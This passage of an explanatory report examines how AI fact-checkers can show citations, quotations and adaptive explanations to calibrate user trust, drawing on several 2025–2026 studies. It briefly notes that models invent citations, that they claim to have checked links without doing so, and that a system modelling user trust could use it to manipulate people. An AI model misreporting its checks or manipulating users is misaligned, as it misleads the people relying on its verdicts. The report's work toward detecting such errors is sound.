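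In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, listing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. But the researchers had chosen sources with mostly accurate information. A fact-checker that misreads an article will cite that article, and the link may appear to support the wrong verdict.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of an AI system for skin conditions, doctors tended to follow recommendations whose citations seemed to support them, even when the recommendations were wrong. This finding rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which recommendations had convincing citations.

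Quoting the passage makes a misreading easier to see. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. The results with matching paragraphs suggest that passages also help in practice, though people compared the paragraphs with extracted details, not verdicts.

Software can also check a quotation before the user sees it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models could find errors planted in legal citations. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the errors in one test and 82% in another, and it wrongly flagged about one good citation in seven. Among the hardest errors that models missed, 92% of those with a verbatim quotation quoted words that were nowhere on the cited page, so an ordinary text search would have caught them.

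Checking that a source exists is simpler but catches less. *GhostCite* does this by comparing titles. This method can miss an invented paper whose title closely resembles a real one, and it can flag a real paper that databases have indexed poorly. *CiteAudit* (2026) warns that general models do not reliably search even when instructed to, so a fact-checker's statement that it has checked a link is weak evidence unless separate software did the checking.

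A fact-checker that finds no source can say so. The review of organisation-backed advisers lists a 2025 study by Kaate and colleagues in which people questioned AI-generated profiles of imaginary customers. Statements that no data existed affected whether people adopted a made-up answer. Such statements may reduce trust in the system somewhat, as Li and Aral's orange highlighting did.

| Practice | Error it could expose | Tested on users? |
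|---|---|---|
| Listing links | Any bad citation, if the user opens it | Yes, on factual questions |
| Putting evidence documents on the same page | Misread evidence | Yes, on fact-checking, but with no group that lacked them |
| Showing the matching passage | A misread or irrelevant source | Yes, on details from articles |
| Searching the cited page for the quoted words | An invented quotation | No, only proposed |
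| Confirming that the source exists | A hallucinated citation | No, only tests of the software |
| Saying that no source was found | An answer without evidence | Yes, with imaginary customers |

### One wrong answer shown three ways

Suppose bus fares in a city doubled last year, and someone asks an AI fact-checker whether they did. The fact-checker finds an article about trains, misses the one about buses, and calls the claim false. It could present this answer in three ways.

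| Display | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Link only | False. Fares rose by a fifth last year. Source: *City Gazette*. |
| Confidence and warning | False (85% confident). Fares rose by a fifth last year. Source: *City Gazette*. AI can make mistakes. |
| Quoted passage | False. The *City Gazette* reported: "Rail passengers will pay 20% more from January." |

With the first display, only people who open the article can discover the mistake, which would be about one user in 100 at the click rate for Google's AI Overviews. Checking that the source exists would not help, because the article is real.

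The second display shows the same warning on right and wrong answers, so the warning can't help users tell them apart. The confidence figure would help only if it were usually lower when the system had the wrong article. Here the figure makes the wrong verdict more convincing, and Warren and colleagues' results suggest that it would also make users lose a little more trust in the system if they later learned the verdict was wrong.

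Anyone who reads the quotation in the third display can see that it is about trains. Some people will skim past the word "rail", but noticing it takes a few seconds and no clicks. If the fact-checker had found the right article, the same display would have quoted a sentence about bus fares doubling, and the verdict would probably have been "true", so users would have had a reason to follow the verdict.

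The quotation also shows what went wrong, so the user can limit their caution to similar claims. Someone who learns from a friend that the verdict was wrong doesn't have that information. No experiment has tested whether these two users would react differently.

A quotation can still mislead if the system picks a true sentence but leaves out its context. Showing the paragraphs before and after the quotation would help, but would give people more to read.

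### Changing the display after an error

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a display that changed with the user's latest trust rating. When the rating was below 5 out of 10, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When it was above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

Supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Showing either kind every time generally worked less well. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Displaying "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low did not help, perhaps because it gave people nothing to think about.

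These experiments used simulated assistants, but Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. Underreliance at moments of low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at moments of high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Across all these moments, the sum of the two rates fell from 83.5 to 68.2. The gap is 100 minus this sum, so it roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 points.

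A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers counted only moments when trust was very low or very high, and the explanations themselves could affect who reached those levels. The groups may therefore have differed in ways other than the help they got.

An AI fact-checker could use the same idea just after a detected error. When a user points out that the article is about trains, the system can infer without a questionnaire that trust has probably fallen. For the next few claims, it could show the user the supporting passage and the strongest conflicting one before giving its verdict. The wary user in the first worked example followed 8 of 16 right verdicts and 2 of 4 wrong ones. If the passages reduced their rejections of right verdicts by about a third, as the explanations did with Llama, they would follow 10 or 11 of the 16. If they still followed 2 of the 4 wrong ones, they would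 get 12 or 13 answers right instead of 10.

After a user catches an error, source passages are safer than the explanations in the experiment, which GPT-4o or Llama wrote to support whichever answer the assistant had given. A fluent argument for the next verdict could persuade the user to drop justified doubts, especially after the assistant has invented a source. Users can check a passage that software has matched to a real page, and they also learn when the system can't find one.

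Low trust may be correct. The doctors in these experiments, for example, were more accurate than the simulated assistant, so a system that always tried to raise low trust could make some users worse off. The system should intervene when a user's trust doesn't match the system's tested accuracy on that kind of claim.

Users who have missed an error are harder to help, because they don't complain and their trust stays high. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how people had interacted with the assistant, but the best method's estimates correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method reliably identified moments of very high or very low trust. They also want users to be told when a system models their trust, because the system could use the same information to manipulate them. A fact-checker could avoid estimating trust by occasionally asking users how often they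 expect it to be right, then showing its tested accuracy next to their answer.
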